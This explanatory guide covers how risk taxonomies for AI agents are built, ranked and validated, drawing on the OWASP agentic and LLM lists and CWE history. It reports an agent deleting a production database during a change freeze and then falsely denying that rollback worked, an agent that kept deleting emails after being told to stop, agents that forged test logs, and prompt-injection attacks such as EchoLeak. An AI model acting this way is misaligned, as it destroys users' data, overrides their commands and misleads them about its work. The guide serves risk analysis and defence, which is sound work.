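# How to build, rank and validate risk taxonomies for AI agents

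## What a risk taxonomy for AI agents is and what it is used for

A risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways a system can cause or suffer harm. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, with some authority delegated by a person or organisation. A chatbot that answers questions about a database only produces text, but an agent with the database password can also change or delete the records. A taxonomy for agents therefore has to cover what a system does as well as what it writes.

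The best-known list of agent risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes short ranked lists of security risks. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (hereafter the Agentic Top 10) on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) offers it to builders, defenders and decision-makers as "a clear starting point for reducing agentic AI risks".

### One event and the words for it

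Replit's coding agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it on a project with a live database. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent deleted this production database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems. The deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

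The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that rollback covered database changes, according to Replit's documentation. The agent also produced an explanation of the deletion that mentioned panicking and disregarding instructions. This explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it in the same way as its false reply about rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

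Writers on security often use seven words loosely, and this event helps to tell them apart.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. At Replit, the hazard was that the agent could reach live data from the development environment, and this was true before anything went wrong. A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many systems, such as giving an agent broader permissions than its task needs. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. Replit's vulnerability was the lack of separation between databases on its platform at the time. Replit's fix removed only that vulnerability, and other coding platforms may still have the same weakness.

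A threat is whatever might turn the flaw into harm, and security specialists usually mean an attacker. Fortune reported no attacker in this case. The agent issued the destructive commands while doing a task its own user had given it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed agent events, has a separate class called "safety failure" for events without an adversary, because terms made for attacks don't naturally fit them.

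An incident is a recorded event in which a system caused harm or nearly did, and harm is the consequence itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that sorts news reports into incidents and hazards. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) classes the event as an incident with economic and reputational harm. The entry's AI-generated summary calls the data loss permanent, which Fortune's report contradicts, so a severity score for this incident would depend on which account the scorer had read.

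Kumar and colleagues also distinguish realized harm, which a real party suffered, from a demonstrated capability. The registry records the Replit deletion as realized. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. The registry records EchoLeak as demonstrated because no source documents a customer who lost data.

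Risk, finally, looks forward. It combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be.

### Categories, orders and scores

A taxonomy defines categories, a ranking orders them, and a score assigns a number to a single case, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does when it rates a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. People confuse the three largely because a top-ten list combines a taxonomy with a ranking, and readers can easily mistake an entry's position for a score that applies to every case filed under it. Kumar and colleagues tag their records with the codes of the Agentic Top 10, but they treat the list as "a searchable index of documented mechanisms" and do not use its numbering to indicate severity.

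A top-ten list also has a cut-off, and readers of the published list cannot tell how close the eleventh risk came to being included. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, report that the working group behind OWASP's other AI list, the LLM Top 10, started its 2026 edition from 20 candidates, folded four into broader entries and held back six.

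Lambros and Wilson say organisations use such lists to decide which risks get a control, a test case or a line in an audit. These decisions depend on different parts of the list.

A team's choice of tests depends mainly on the categories in its taxonomy, since it rarely writes tests for a failure that the taxonomy leaves out. For example, each of the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, puts an attacker's instruction inside a tool's response. When Kumar and colleagues mapped these cases onto the twelve kinds of system in their registry, the cases fell into only three. Because every case needs an attacker, a company could run the whole benchmark without testing for what happened to Lemkin.

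Organizations use a ranking of risks to decide which controls to buy first, because they can't afford to address every risk. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its 2026 LLM Top 10, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, says of the third-ranked risk that it "tells enterprises where to start". But a ranking doesn't show what a control costs or how much of the risk it removes, so a cheap, effective control for the sixth risk may deserve funding before an expensive, less effective one for the first.

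Auditors need the categories as a checklist, with definitions precise enough that two auditors looking at the same system record the same finding. They also need to connect one list to another. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition of the LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, so compliance teams don't have to do the mapping themselves.

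To report an incident, an organisation needs a category that identifies the kind of event, and often a score to judge whether it was serious enough to report or escalate. A ranking of categories is of little use here, because a category's general importance does not change how bad a particular incident was.

### The Agentic Top 10 and the LLM Top 10

The entries in the Agentic Top 10 are coded ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The descriptions below summarize the evidence that Kumar and colleagues require for each code and the explanations that John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gave in a January 2026 presentation, *Agentic Security*.

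- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: text from an attacker, hidden for instance in an email or a PDF, redirects the agent to the attacker's objective.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way while staying within its permissions.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent, or someone working through it, exploits credentials or authority that it inherited or should never have held.
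- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a plugin, package, model or tool server that the agent relies on is hostile, or someone has tampered with it.
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: code or commands run by a path that should not have allowed them to run.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: corrupted content in the agent's memory or in the documents it retrieves distorts its later work.
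- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters, intercepts or replays messages between agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: a fault in one place spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person relies on wrong or deceptive output from an agent and takes the damaging step personally.
- ASI10, Rogue Agents: the agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope.

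*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites the Replit deletion as its example of ASI10, though the incident could arguably fit under other entries.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of the LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. Its first four entries are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and supply chain. Data and model poisoning is fifth, followed by unbounded consumption, misinformation and hidden context exposure. Vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, and improper output handling is tenth. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it that makes the model follow the writer's instructions instead of its user's or developer's.

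Invicti explains that the LLM Top 10 covers the model as a component inside an application. The Agentic Top 10 covers the model as an actor that can call tools, carry memory between sessions, and cause downstream effects. A program that summarises support tickets for a human clerk belongs under the LLM list. If the same model can also issue refunds and remember customers, the agentic list applies as well. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the security company Mend.io, suggests classifying each component by asking whether it can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps state between sessions, and what it can write to.

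The two lists overlap in practice. Excessive agency, third on the LLM list, concerns damaging actions that follow from a model's output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives its main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, a description that also fits the Replit agent. Adding up incidents across both lists therefore risks counting the same event twice.

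### What the numbers on a list allow

Risk lists contain many numbers, which do not all support the same arithmetic. In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out the four types of scale usually used to distinguish them. Each scale in the table allows all the arithmetic that the scales above it allow.

| Scale | What its values convey | Example | Arithmetic it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | A name | The code ASI04 on an incident record | Counting cases per category; finding the most common category |
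| Ordinal | An order, with gaps of unknown size | Low, medium and high severity | Comparing greater and less; taking the median |
| Interval | Equal gaps, but an arbitrary zero | The calendar date of an incident | Subtracting; taking the mean |
| Ratio | Equal gaps and a true zero | Money lost in an incident | Multiplying and dividing, so that "twice as much" has a meaning |

Treating an ordinal scale as an interval scale causes the most trouble. Suppose that system A has had three incidents, rated low, low and high, and system B has had three, all rated medium. An analyst who codes the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 gets a mean of about 1.7 for A and 2 for B, so B looks worse. Another analyst, who thinks high-severity incidents are far worse than the rest, codes the ratings as 1, 2 and 10. This gives a mean of 4 for A and 2 for B, so A looks worse. An ordinal scale contains only the order of the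 ratings, and both codings preserve that order, so the analysts' choice of numbers determined which system looked worse. The median avoids this problem because it is low for A and medium for B under either coding.

A code such as ASI04 can be nominal or ordinal, depending on how it is used. As a label on a record it is nominal, and renumbering the list would change nothing. If a reader takes it to mean fourth in importance, it becomes ordinal. Ordinal ranks do not show how far apart entries are, so the second entry need not carry twice the risk of the fourth, and the gap between first and second place may be enormous or just the chance result of a few votes.

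Multiplying ranks or severity labels can't produce a dollar figure, so budgeting for controls requires estimates on ratio scales, such as a probability and a loss in dollars. For example, an organisation that estimates a 2 per cent yearly chance of a destructive deletion, and a loss of $500,000 from one, can multiply the two to get an expected loss of $10,000 a year and compare that with the price of a control.

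### Three tests for a list

A list of agent risks can fail in three separate ways, so it has to answer three questions.

A taxonomy's categories should cover real events, and two people who read the same report should put the event in the same category. The Replit deletion is hard to classify because it had no attacker and could fit several categories.

To judge whether a taxonomy ranks risks in the right order, someone must first decide what matters, whether that is the number of incidents, the money lost, the worst plausible outcome or the harm that a defender could still prevent. A ranking may do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Lambros and Wilson compared the expert ranking behind the LLM Top 10 with public incident records and found only weak agreement, but this alone doesn't show whether the experts or the records are closer to the truth.

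OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM Top 10 in its first 48 hours. Downloads measure the list's reach, but finding out whether it improves decisions would require comparing teams that used it with similar teams that did not. The comparison would cover what each group tested, what it bought and how much harm it later suffered.

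## What the history of software weakness lists teaches

Researchers began sorting software security flaws into types in the 1970s. Early schemes included those from two American studies of operating systems, RISOS and Protection Analysis, and Taimur Aslam of Purdue University added another in the 1990s. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) held all three to the standard of biology, where each species has exactly one place in the classification. Using two security flaws as examples, they showed that each scheme allowed more than one classification of the same flaw. Bishop and Bailey wanted to count the known flaws of each type and use the counts to decide where to direct effort, but such counts mean little if two people can assign the same flaw to different types.

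### Names before categories

MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, first had to work out when different security products listed the same flaw under different names. Its security staff used scanners and intrusion detectors from several vendors, each with its own list of flaws. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One product called it "nfs-guess", another called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory grouped it with other flaws. A search for all NFS flaws returned 20 entries in one database and 4 in another, so nobody could tell how many there were. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) mentions one web flaw that reportedly had 10 names.

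Mann and Christey proposed a plain list of names without any classification. Translating between ten databases takes 45 tables, one for every pair, but only ten if each database is matched to a shared list. They pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table. Security specialists could not agree on a classification either, but they knew enough to start a list of names.

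Even a plain list needs a rule about what counts as one item. Mann and Christey chose a level of detail between a broad category such as "buffer overflow" and each fault in each piece of software, because existing tools already worked at about that level. MITRE launched the list in 1999 as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of individual software vulnerabilities.

### From examples to types

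MITRE then used the entries in CVE to build categories of flaw because, according to its *History*, the rough groups its staff had used to run CVE were not detailed enough for companies selling code-scanning tools. In 2005 it sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into 290 types of flaw and called the result PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers. The Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a taxonomy from about the same time, started instead from what programmers needed to learn. It divided coding errors into seven broad groups, such as input validation and misuse of programming interfaces, plus one extra group.

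In 2006 MITRE combined these and other schemes into the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types that now has more than 900 entries. Each type has a CWE number, whereas CVE numbers identify individual vulnerabilities.

Merging the schemes caused trouble. Christey (2008) recalls in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* that many people took turns maintaining the catalogue and classified weaknesses inconsistently. Users struggled to find the right entry, and maintainers could easily add duplicates. For example, the category "Web Problems" did not include cross-site scripting, one of the most common web flaws.

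MITRE responded by building several "views", each arranging the entries for a different purpose, instead of a single tree for everyone. According to MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, one view groups about 400 weaknesses under headings familiar to programmers, and another arranges every weakness in a deep tree for researchers. The research tree is organised by the faulty behaviour and the resource it affects. It leaves out programming language, impact and frequency because these can all vary for the same weakness.

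### One flaw at five levels

The research tree sorts weaknesses into four levels of abstraction. A pillar is the most general kind of mistake. A class is narrower but still independent of any particular language or technology. A base has enough detail to suggest how to detect or prevent the weakness, and a variant is specific to a particular language, technology or resource.

CVE-2023-38545, a flaw in the data-transfer program curl, shows how they fit together. In some circumstances, curl copied a long host name into a buffer too small to hold it and overwrote neighbouring memory in the heap, the area from which a program takes memory as it runs. The table places this flaw in two successively broader classes.

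| Level | CWE entry | What went wrong, at this level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow | The program wrote past the end of a buffer in the heap |
| Base | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | The program wrote outside a buffer, wherever the buffer was |
| Class | CWE-119, improper restriction of operations within a memory buffer | The program read or wrote outside a buffer |
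| Class | CWE-118, incorrect access of an indexable resource | The program went outside the limits of a buffer, file or similar resource |
| Pillar | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime | The program mismanaged a resource |

A programmer can act on either of the first two rows, but the last could describe thousands of unrelated bugs. MITRE therefore tells people to choose a base or variant whenever they can, but they don't always do so. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) notes that the software company Red Hat filed the curl flaw under CWE-119. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which the US standards agency NIST adds weakness labels and severity scores to CVE records, listed it under CWE-787. Both labels are correct, but an analyst counting out-of-bounds writes would find the flaw in the NVD and miss it in Red Hat's database.

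Some vulnerabilities need more than one label because one weakness leads to another. In Christey's example of such a chain, a program makes an incorrect calculation (CWE-682), so it fails to put the end marker on a piece of text (CWE-170) and then reads or writes outside a buffer (CWE-119). Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed private keys in servers' memory, has the NVD label CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read. NIST's *BF Tool APP Tutorial* objects that this label reflects only the final error and leaves out the bug that caused it.

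MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes a chain from a composite, in which several weaknesses must be present at once. Removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk, so a defender can remove whichever is easiest.

### What went wrong in use

The most common complaint is that labels are too broad. MITRE's *Supplemental Details*, published with its 2022 ranking of weaknesses, lists the worst cases. Many records were labeled CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), which often described only what an attacker gained. More than 300 weaknesses can expose information, so the label gives a developer almost no idea what to fix. "Improper access control" (CWE-284) is similarly broad, and people also interpret "access control" in different ways.

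Other records have no label. *Unveiling Hidden Links* found that 25.39 per cent of NVD's records and 42.33 per cent of Red Hat's had none. Where both databases labelled the same vulnerability, their labels differed in 44.3 per cent of cases. Training labellers better would not fix all of this, because some vendors publish only the impact of a flaw. MITRE found at least 2,507 vulnerabilities from 2020 and 2021 with too little information to identify a weakness. It leaves unlabelled records out of its ranking, so a weakness that vendors tend to describe vaguely will rank lower than it should.

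A third problem came from an attempt to make labelling easier. NVD's analysts normally choose from View-1003, a reduced set of about 130 weaknesses. Until 2025, when MITRE compiled its yearly ranking, the CWE Top 25, it converted each label to its closest ancestor in that set and, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, excluded any label without one. Heap-based buffer overflow was not in the set, so MITRE counted every case of it as an out-of-bounds write. In 2025 MITRE used the original labels instead. This preserves more detail, but a weakness that rose or fell sharply that year may have moved only because the counting changed.

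MITRE used the original labels but still had to check them. Automated checks flagged 9,468 of the 39,080 records in the 2025 data because their labels looked too broad or possibly mistaken. MITRE asked the 281 organisations that had published the flagged records to review them, and received answers on 26 per cent. It also found that one large contributor often attached both a precise label and its broader parent. The ranking would have counted both, so MITRE removed the parents.

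### How many labels are wrong

MITRE studied labelling errors as early as 2008. In *CWE Mapping Analysis*, Loveless (2008) examined 573 items from two commercial scanning tools and a programming reference. Exact matches with a CWE entry were the most common result, but some items could reasonably fit several entries. For instance, unlocking a software component twice could count as releasing a resource improperly, locking it insufficiently or repeating an operation that should happen once. Loveless reports that such cases caused more discussion and more changes of mind than any others.

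The largest audit so far uses language models. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a vulnerability's description, advisory, code and fix, and picks the weakness that fits best. They did not train it on NVD's labels, since it would have learned the errors they wanted to find. A second model judged each disagreement between the tool and NVD. The audit covered 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed between 2017 and 2026, with the following results:

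| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| NVD and the tool chose the same label | 49.70% |
| The labels differed, but overlap in the catalogue made both defensible | 25.01% |
| NVD's label was defensible on another reading of the evidence | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicted NVD's label or gave it no support | 3.63% |
| NVD's label was right and the tool was wrong | 15.30% |

Most of the disagreements are about precision, so the first row does not mean that half of NVD's labels are wrong. In the last row, the tool was wrong. Two of the researchers then checked the 564 apparently wrong labels by hand and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8 per cent of the whole sample. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the second model missed 8 of 50 known errors in a test. The sample contains only vulnerabilities with a public fix, and labels may be worse where analysts have no code to read.

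The most common mistake, at 23.1 per cent of the confirmed errors, was labelling a vulnerability by its consequence instead of its cause. In one case, a program reused a number that its encryption method requires to be unique, which let attackers recover an authentication key. NVD filed this under exposure of sensitive information, so someone searching for the cryptographic error would not find it. In another 21.3 per cent, the label came from the right family of weaknesses but was the wrong member, such as a write where the evidence showed a read.

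These errors would be hard to correct with simple rules. The 434 wrong labels involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right categories, and in four-fifths of cases the two categories belonged to different families of weaknesses. Severe vulnerabilities were labelled no better than moderate ones. Label quality varied much more with who did the labelling. Labels matched the tool's exactly in 84 per cent of records from the security company Wordfence and 39 per cent of Red Hat's, although some of that gap may come from the kinds of flaw each one handles.

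### From surveys to records

The CWE Top 25 began as a survey. For the 2010 edition, more than 20 organisations rated candidate weaknesses for how common and important they were. MITRE published another edition in 2011 and then none until 2019. That year it began calculating the ranking from NVD records, combining how often each weakness appeared with its average severity score. Sheridan (2019), in *MITRE Releases 2019 List of Top 25 Software Weaknesses*, quotes MITRE's judgment that the survey had been "labor-intensive and subjective". Drew Buttner of MITRE said the team wanted something more objective and closer to what happens in the real world.

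The new method depended on the labels. In 2019, CWE-119 ranked first and improper input validation (CWE-20) ranked third, but MITRE now advises against using either label because they are so broad. MITRE's staff corrected several thousand labels before calculating that first list, so the "objective" ranking also involved a good deal of expert judgment.

The records are also incomplete. MITRE acknowledges that CVE typically doesn't cover flaws in online services, in software built for one organisation, or in products that developers fix before release. Researchers and their tools are better at finding some weaknesses than others. Counting vulnerabilities also gives coding slips more weight than design mistakes. A web application might have many cross-site scripting flaws and only one weak login system, though an attacker could compromise the whole application through that login.

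OWASP's Top 10 for web applications is older than its two AI lists. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight categories from test data contributed by security companies and other organisations, and two from a survey of practitioners. It measured each weakness by the share of applications with at least one instance, so a scanner that found the same weakness a thousand times in one application added no more to the count than a scanner that found it once.

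OWASP reserves two places on its list for risks chosen by a survey of practitioners, because test data describe the past. Researchers have to discover a new kind of flaw, work out how to test for it, and build the test into tools, which can take years. Practitioners may see the problem long before it appears in the data. In 2021 the survey added server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, and failures of logging and monitoring, which are hard to test for. The 2025 edition kept the survey. Practitioners may also vote for whatever has been in the news, but reserving only two places limits the damage if they do.

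### What carries over to agents

Much of this experience applies directly to AI agents. The Replit deletion appears in both the OECD's monitor and the registry by Kumar and colleagues. A shared identifier would let an analyst who combines the two count the incident once, even if the two sources categorize it differently.

The Agentic Top 10 already confuses causes with consequences. Cascading Failures (ASI08) and Rogue Agents (ASI10) both describe what happened, whatever caused it. Labelling the Replit deletion ASI10 does little to help a developer prevent the next one. It would be more useful to record the deletion as a composite of three conditions: the agent could reach live data, it could run destructive commands, and nobody had to approve them. Removing any one of these conditions would probably have saved the database.

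A list of ten categories is also much coarser than View-1003, which MITRE found too coarse even with its 130 entries. People who record agent incidents should write down the specific causes, in order where one led to another, and work out the top-ten code from them, because they can't recover those causes from a broad code later. They also need a label for "not enough information", so that nobody has to guess.

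Ordinary software flaws in AI products fit the existing catalogue well. CVE-2024-25639 concerns an AI application that displayed a model's output without cleaning it first, so a malicious document could use prompt injection to run a script on the user's page. The organisation that published the record correctly labelled this as cross-site scripting. Nong and colleagues found that NVD had then added the label "command injection", for which there was no evidence.

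### Where the analogy fails

Many agent failures involve no such flaw. MITRE's guidance defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses "that can be exploited", and in the Replit case nobody was exploiting anything. The command that deleted the database was valid, and at another time the user might have wanted to run it. It was wrong because of the freeze, which no scanner could have detected from the command alone.

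The nearest idea in CWE is "business logic", a term for problems that people can recognise only if they know the rules of a particular business. MITRE discourages the term and notes in its glossary that automatic analysis may miss these problems because the code produces no clear error. Much of what can go wrong with agents belongs in this neglected category.

Repairs also differ between software and agents. A correct length check stops a buffer overflow every time. Retraining a model or rewriting its instructions usually makes a bad action less likely without ruling it out, so the same failure can recur. Limits on an agent's permissions are more dependable, but they apply only to one deployment, and another customer may set them differently.

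This also makes labels harder to check. Nong and colleagues could often settle a dispute by reading the patch to see what the programmers had changed. When an agent misuses its legitimate access, there may be no patch. Whoever classifies the incident then needs logs of the agent's actions and permissions, which the company that holds them may never publish.

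## Drawing the categories

Missing logs make agent incidents hard to classify, and badly drawn categories can too. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the auditing firm Eticas, cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They complain that regulators can't readily compare audits based on such different schemes. Anyone drawing up another taxonomy has to decide who will use it, what it sorts, how broad its categories are, whether a case can have several labels, and which cases to leave out.

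### Users, decisions and the thing sorted

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013), Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann start with what a taxonomy's users need. In their example, computer buyers who want processing power need categories based on the processor, the memory and the efficiency of the operating system. Buyers who care about how they will use the machine need categories based on its interface and the number of applications it can run at once. Every category should follow from a single underlying property, which they call the "meta-characteristic". They aim for useful taxonomies because they do not think anyone can define a correct one.

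The best way to categorize agent risks depends on who will use the categories. An engineer who has to prevent another deletion like Replit's needs risks grouped by cause, while an insurer who pays for the lost data needs them grouped by type of loss and may have little interest in the cause.

The designer then has to decide what the categories should classify. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's safety monitor for agents, objects to taxonomies that list prompt injection beside unauthorized access. Prompt injection is a source of problems, and unauthorized access may well be one of its results. The monitor therefore labels each unsafe case by its source, its failure mode (how the agent misbehaved) and the real-world harm.

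Galdon Clavell and colleagues found lists that put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. An auditor would test for the bias, measure the outcomes and perhaps recommend a change to the team, but a flat list does not show which action each entry needs.

The Replit deletion shows why this choice matters. OWASP labels it Rogue Agents, which draws attention to the agent's conduct. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts breakdowns between people and agents, uses the same deletion as an example of "insufficient control" because the freeze on changes did not hold. The second label is more useful to someone designing a freeze that works.

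A company could also sort incidents by the control that would have stopped them, such as a required approval. This would help with budgeting, but the groups would change whenever a new control became available.

### Breadth, labels and limits

Broad categories are easy to apply but may give the user very little information. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), 26 workers were asked to classify 130 workplace risks under three taxonomies. They could nearly always find a fitting category in one of these, the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, but 52 per cent of their answers fell into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

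A taxonomy with very narrow categories takes too long to search. A hierarchy like CWE's reduces the problem by offering several levels, but the designer still needs a rule for when to split a category. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk if testing it would need two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. This rule currently gives them 70 subcategories.

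Wang and colleagues were interested in what users can do, so they split categories where the user's options differed. In one of their incidents, a coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds, leaving the user no time to react. In another, an agent kept deleting emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop. An auditor might test both with the same simulated deletion, but the first user needed an approval step and the second needed a stop command that worked.

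The number of labels per case depends partly on the formal definition of a taxonomy. Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two options, such that every object has exactly one option in each dimension. The options in each dimension must therefore be mutually exclusive and cover every case. A flat list of ten risks with one label per case is a taxonomy with a single dimension.

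Real incidents often don't fit a single dimension. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied failures of coding assistants and gave incidents several labels where needed, because many involved more than one failure. It still drew sharp boundaries between the categories. It labels an agent's unsupported claim to have done something "deception", and uses "fabrication" only if the agent also forged evidence, such as a fake test log. Neither term implies that the model intended to mislead.

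A taxonomy that allows several labels per incident can satisfy the formal definition if each category becomes its own yes-or-no dimension. Analysts then have to be careful with totals, because one incident can count towards several categories. Five of the twelve categories used by Wang and colleagues account for 692 labels across 695 incidents, so the shares of all twelve add up to far more than 100 per cent.

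Designers also have to say what falls outside the taxonomy. Al Hasan and Biswas cover only unintended harm during ordinary use, which excludes attacks. Wang and colleagues require an actual failure or harm. EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability that researchers demonstrated without a known victim, therefore falls outside both, although OWASP uses it as the example for the first entry in the Agentic Top 10. Out-of-scope cases need a different code from in-scope cases that fit no category. If the number of uncategorized in-scope cases grows, the taxonomy probably needs a new category.

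### A procedure with a stopping rule

Many designers skip these decisions or leave them unexplained. Nickerson and colleagues reviewed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business, and found no stated method in 30 of them. They responded with a procedure that designers repeat until the taxonomy meets conditions set in advance.

The designer first chooses the meta-characteristic and the stopping conditions. Each round then goes in one of two directions:

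- From cases to concepts: the designer takes a sample of real objects, notes the features that distinguish them, and groups those features into dimensions.
- From concepts to cases: the designer proposes dimensions from theory or experience, then looks for real objects that fit each option.

A designer who has plenty of data but little understanding of the field should start from cases, and one who understands the field but has little data should start from concepts. A designer with neither should study the field first. Later rounds can switch between the two approaches. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), which classifies what people ask of chatbots, used dialogues for its first two rounds and the research literature for its third.

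Suppose a company running coding agents wants a taxonomy to help it choose controls. It begins with the Replit deletion and EchoLeak, and finds two dimensions it can act on. The first is whether outside text steered the agent, and the second is whether the agent used its access to read data or change it. The company then adds a case from Al Hasan and Biswas, in which Claude Code set up an oversized cloud database and the developer discovered the mistake six months later from a $2,400 bill. Neither reading nor changing data describes this use of access well, so the company adds "spending money" as a third option in the second dimension, which suggests a spending cap as a control. Because this round added an option, the company has to do another round.

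Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions for stopping. The designer must have examined every object or a representative sample. In the last round, the designer must not have merged or split any object, or added, merged or split any dimension or option. Every option must have at least one real object, and the taxonomy must contain no duplicate dimensions, options or combinations of options.

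They add five conditions that depend on judgment. The taxonomy should be concise, distinguish the objects well enough to be interesting, cover the field, leave room for additions, and help explain the objects. The first two conflict, because every new dimension separates the objects better but makes the taxonomy harder to use.

The requirement that every category contain a real example is a problem for risk taxonomies, because a serious harm may not have happened yet. If designers deleted its category, nobody would look for it. Nickerson and colleagues let designers choose their own stopping conditions, so designers of a risk taxonomy can keep the empty category and note that it has no recorded cases.

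The procedure has become standard in information systems research, but following it does not guarantee a good taxonomy. *An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) examined 164 articles and found that researchers applied such methods inconsistently and often didn't report clearly what they had done. Only 56 of the articles evaluated their taxonomy. When the procedure stops, the categories have settled for the cases examined so far, and a designer with a narrow sample can reach that point quickly.

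### Concepts, generated scenarios and recorded cases

Recent agent taxonomies began from very different material.

| Taxonomy | Starting material | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | Three questions about where a risk comes from, how it appears in the agent's behaviour and what harm it causes | 8 sources, 11 failure modes and 10 harms |
| Workplace agents, by La Malfa and colleagues | 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 incidents and 11 failure cases from a study that deliberately provoked agents | 15 categories with 44 sub-categories |
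| Coding assistants, by Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 problem reports on GitHub and 185 research papers | 33 failure types in 7 groups |
| Human-agent interaction, by Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents from two public databases | 12 failure modes in 3 stages |

Starting from concepts lets a designer describe events that nobody has recorded. AgentDoG's 29 labels allow 880 combinations of source, failure mode and harm. But the designer still has to decide which dimension each risk belongs to. *AgentDoG* first treats unauthorized access as a harm, then a page later as agent behavior. It also lists incorrect tool selection as a source, but classifies choosing a malicious tool as a failure mode.

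Designers who start from concepts can also miss risks that their questions don't cover. AgentDoG traces risks to the user's input, the agent's surroundings, its tools and its own reasoning. None of these sources covers a company unnecessarily giving an agent access to live data. The omission makes sense for a monitor that reads a record of the agent's actions, but an engineer repairing Replit's platform would need another dimension for how the agent was set up.

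La Malfa and colleagues wanted to find risks before they caused recorded harm. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five risk scenarios for each. They had the same model match the scenarios to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. They looked for themes among the scenarios that did not match, and added categories and sub-categories where the existing ones were not enough.

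This process is partly circular. The prompt described a framework of agents, goals, surroundings and workers and included an instruction to consider each layer, so finding risks in every layer is weak evidence that the framework is right. The process could also miss a risk if the model generated no scenario for it. If the model assigned an unusual scenario to an existing category, the researchers would not have seen that scenario among the unmatched ones.

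The checks on the scenarios don't solve this problem. Workers in ten occupations rated a sample for plausibility, giving it an average of 4.03 out of 5, and a Google model rated the full set 4.81. These ratings suggest that the scenarios make sense, but rating a list of risks doesn't show what is missing from it. The Google model also rated the scenarios as very familiar, and La Malfa and colleagues themselves ask whether a language model would have difficulty finding new kinds of risk.

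None of the 8,356 model-generated scenarios fell under "Geopolitical and Security Risks". That category came entirely from recorded incidents, which made up less than 3 per cent of the material.

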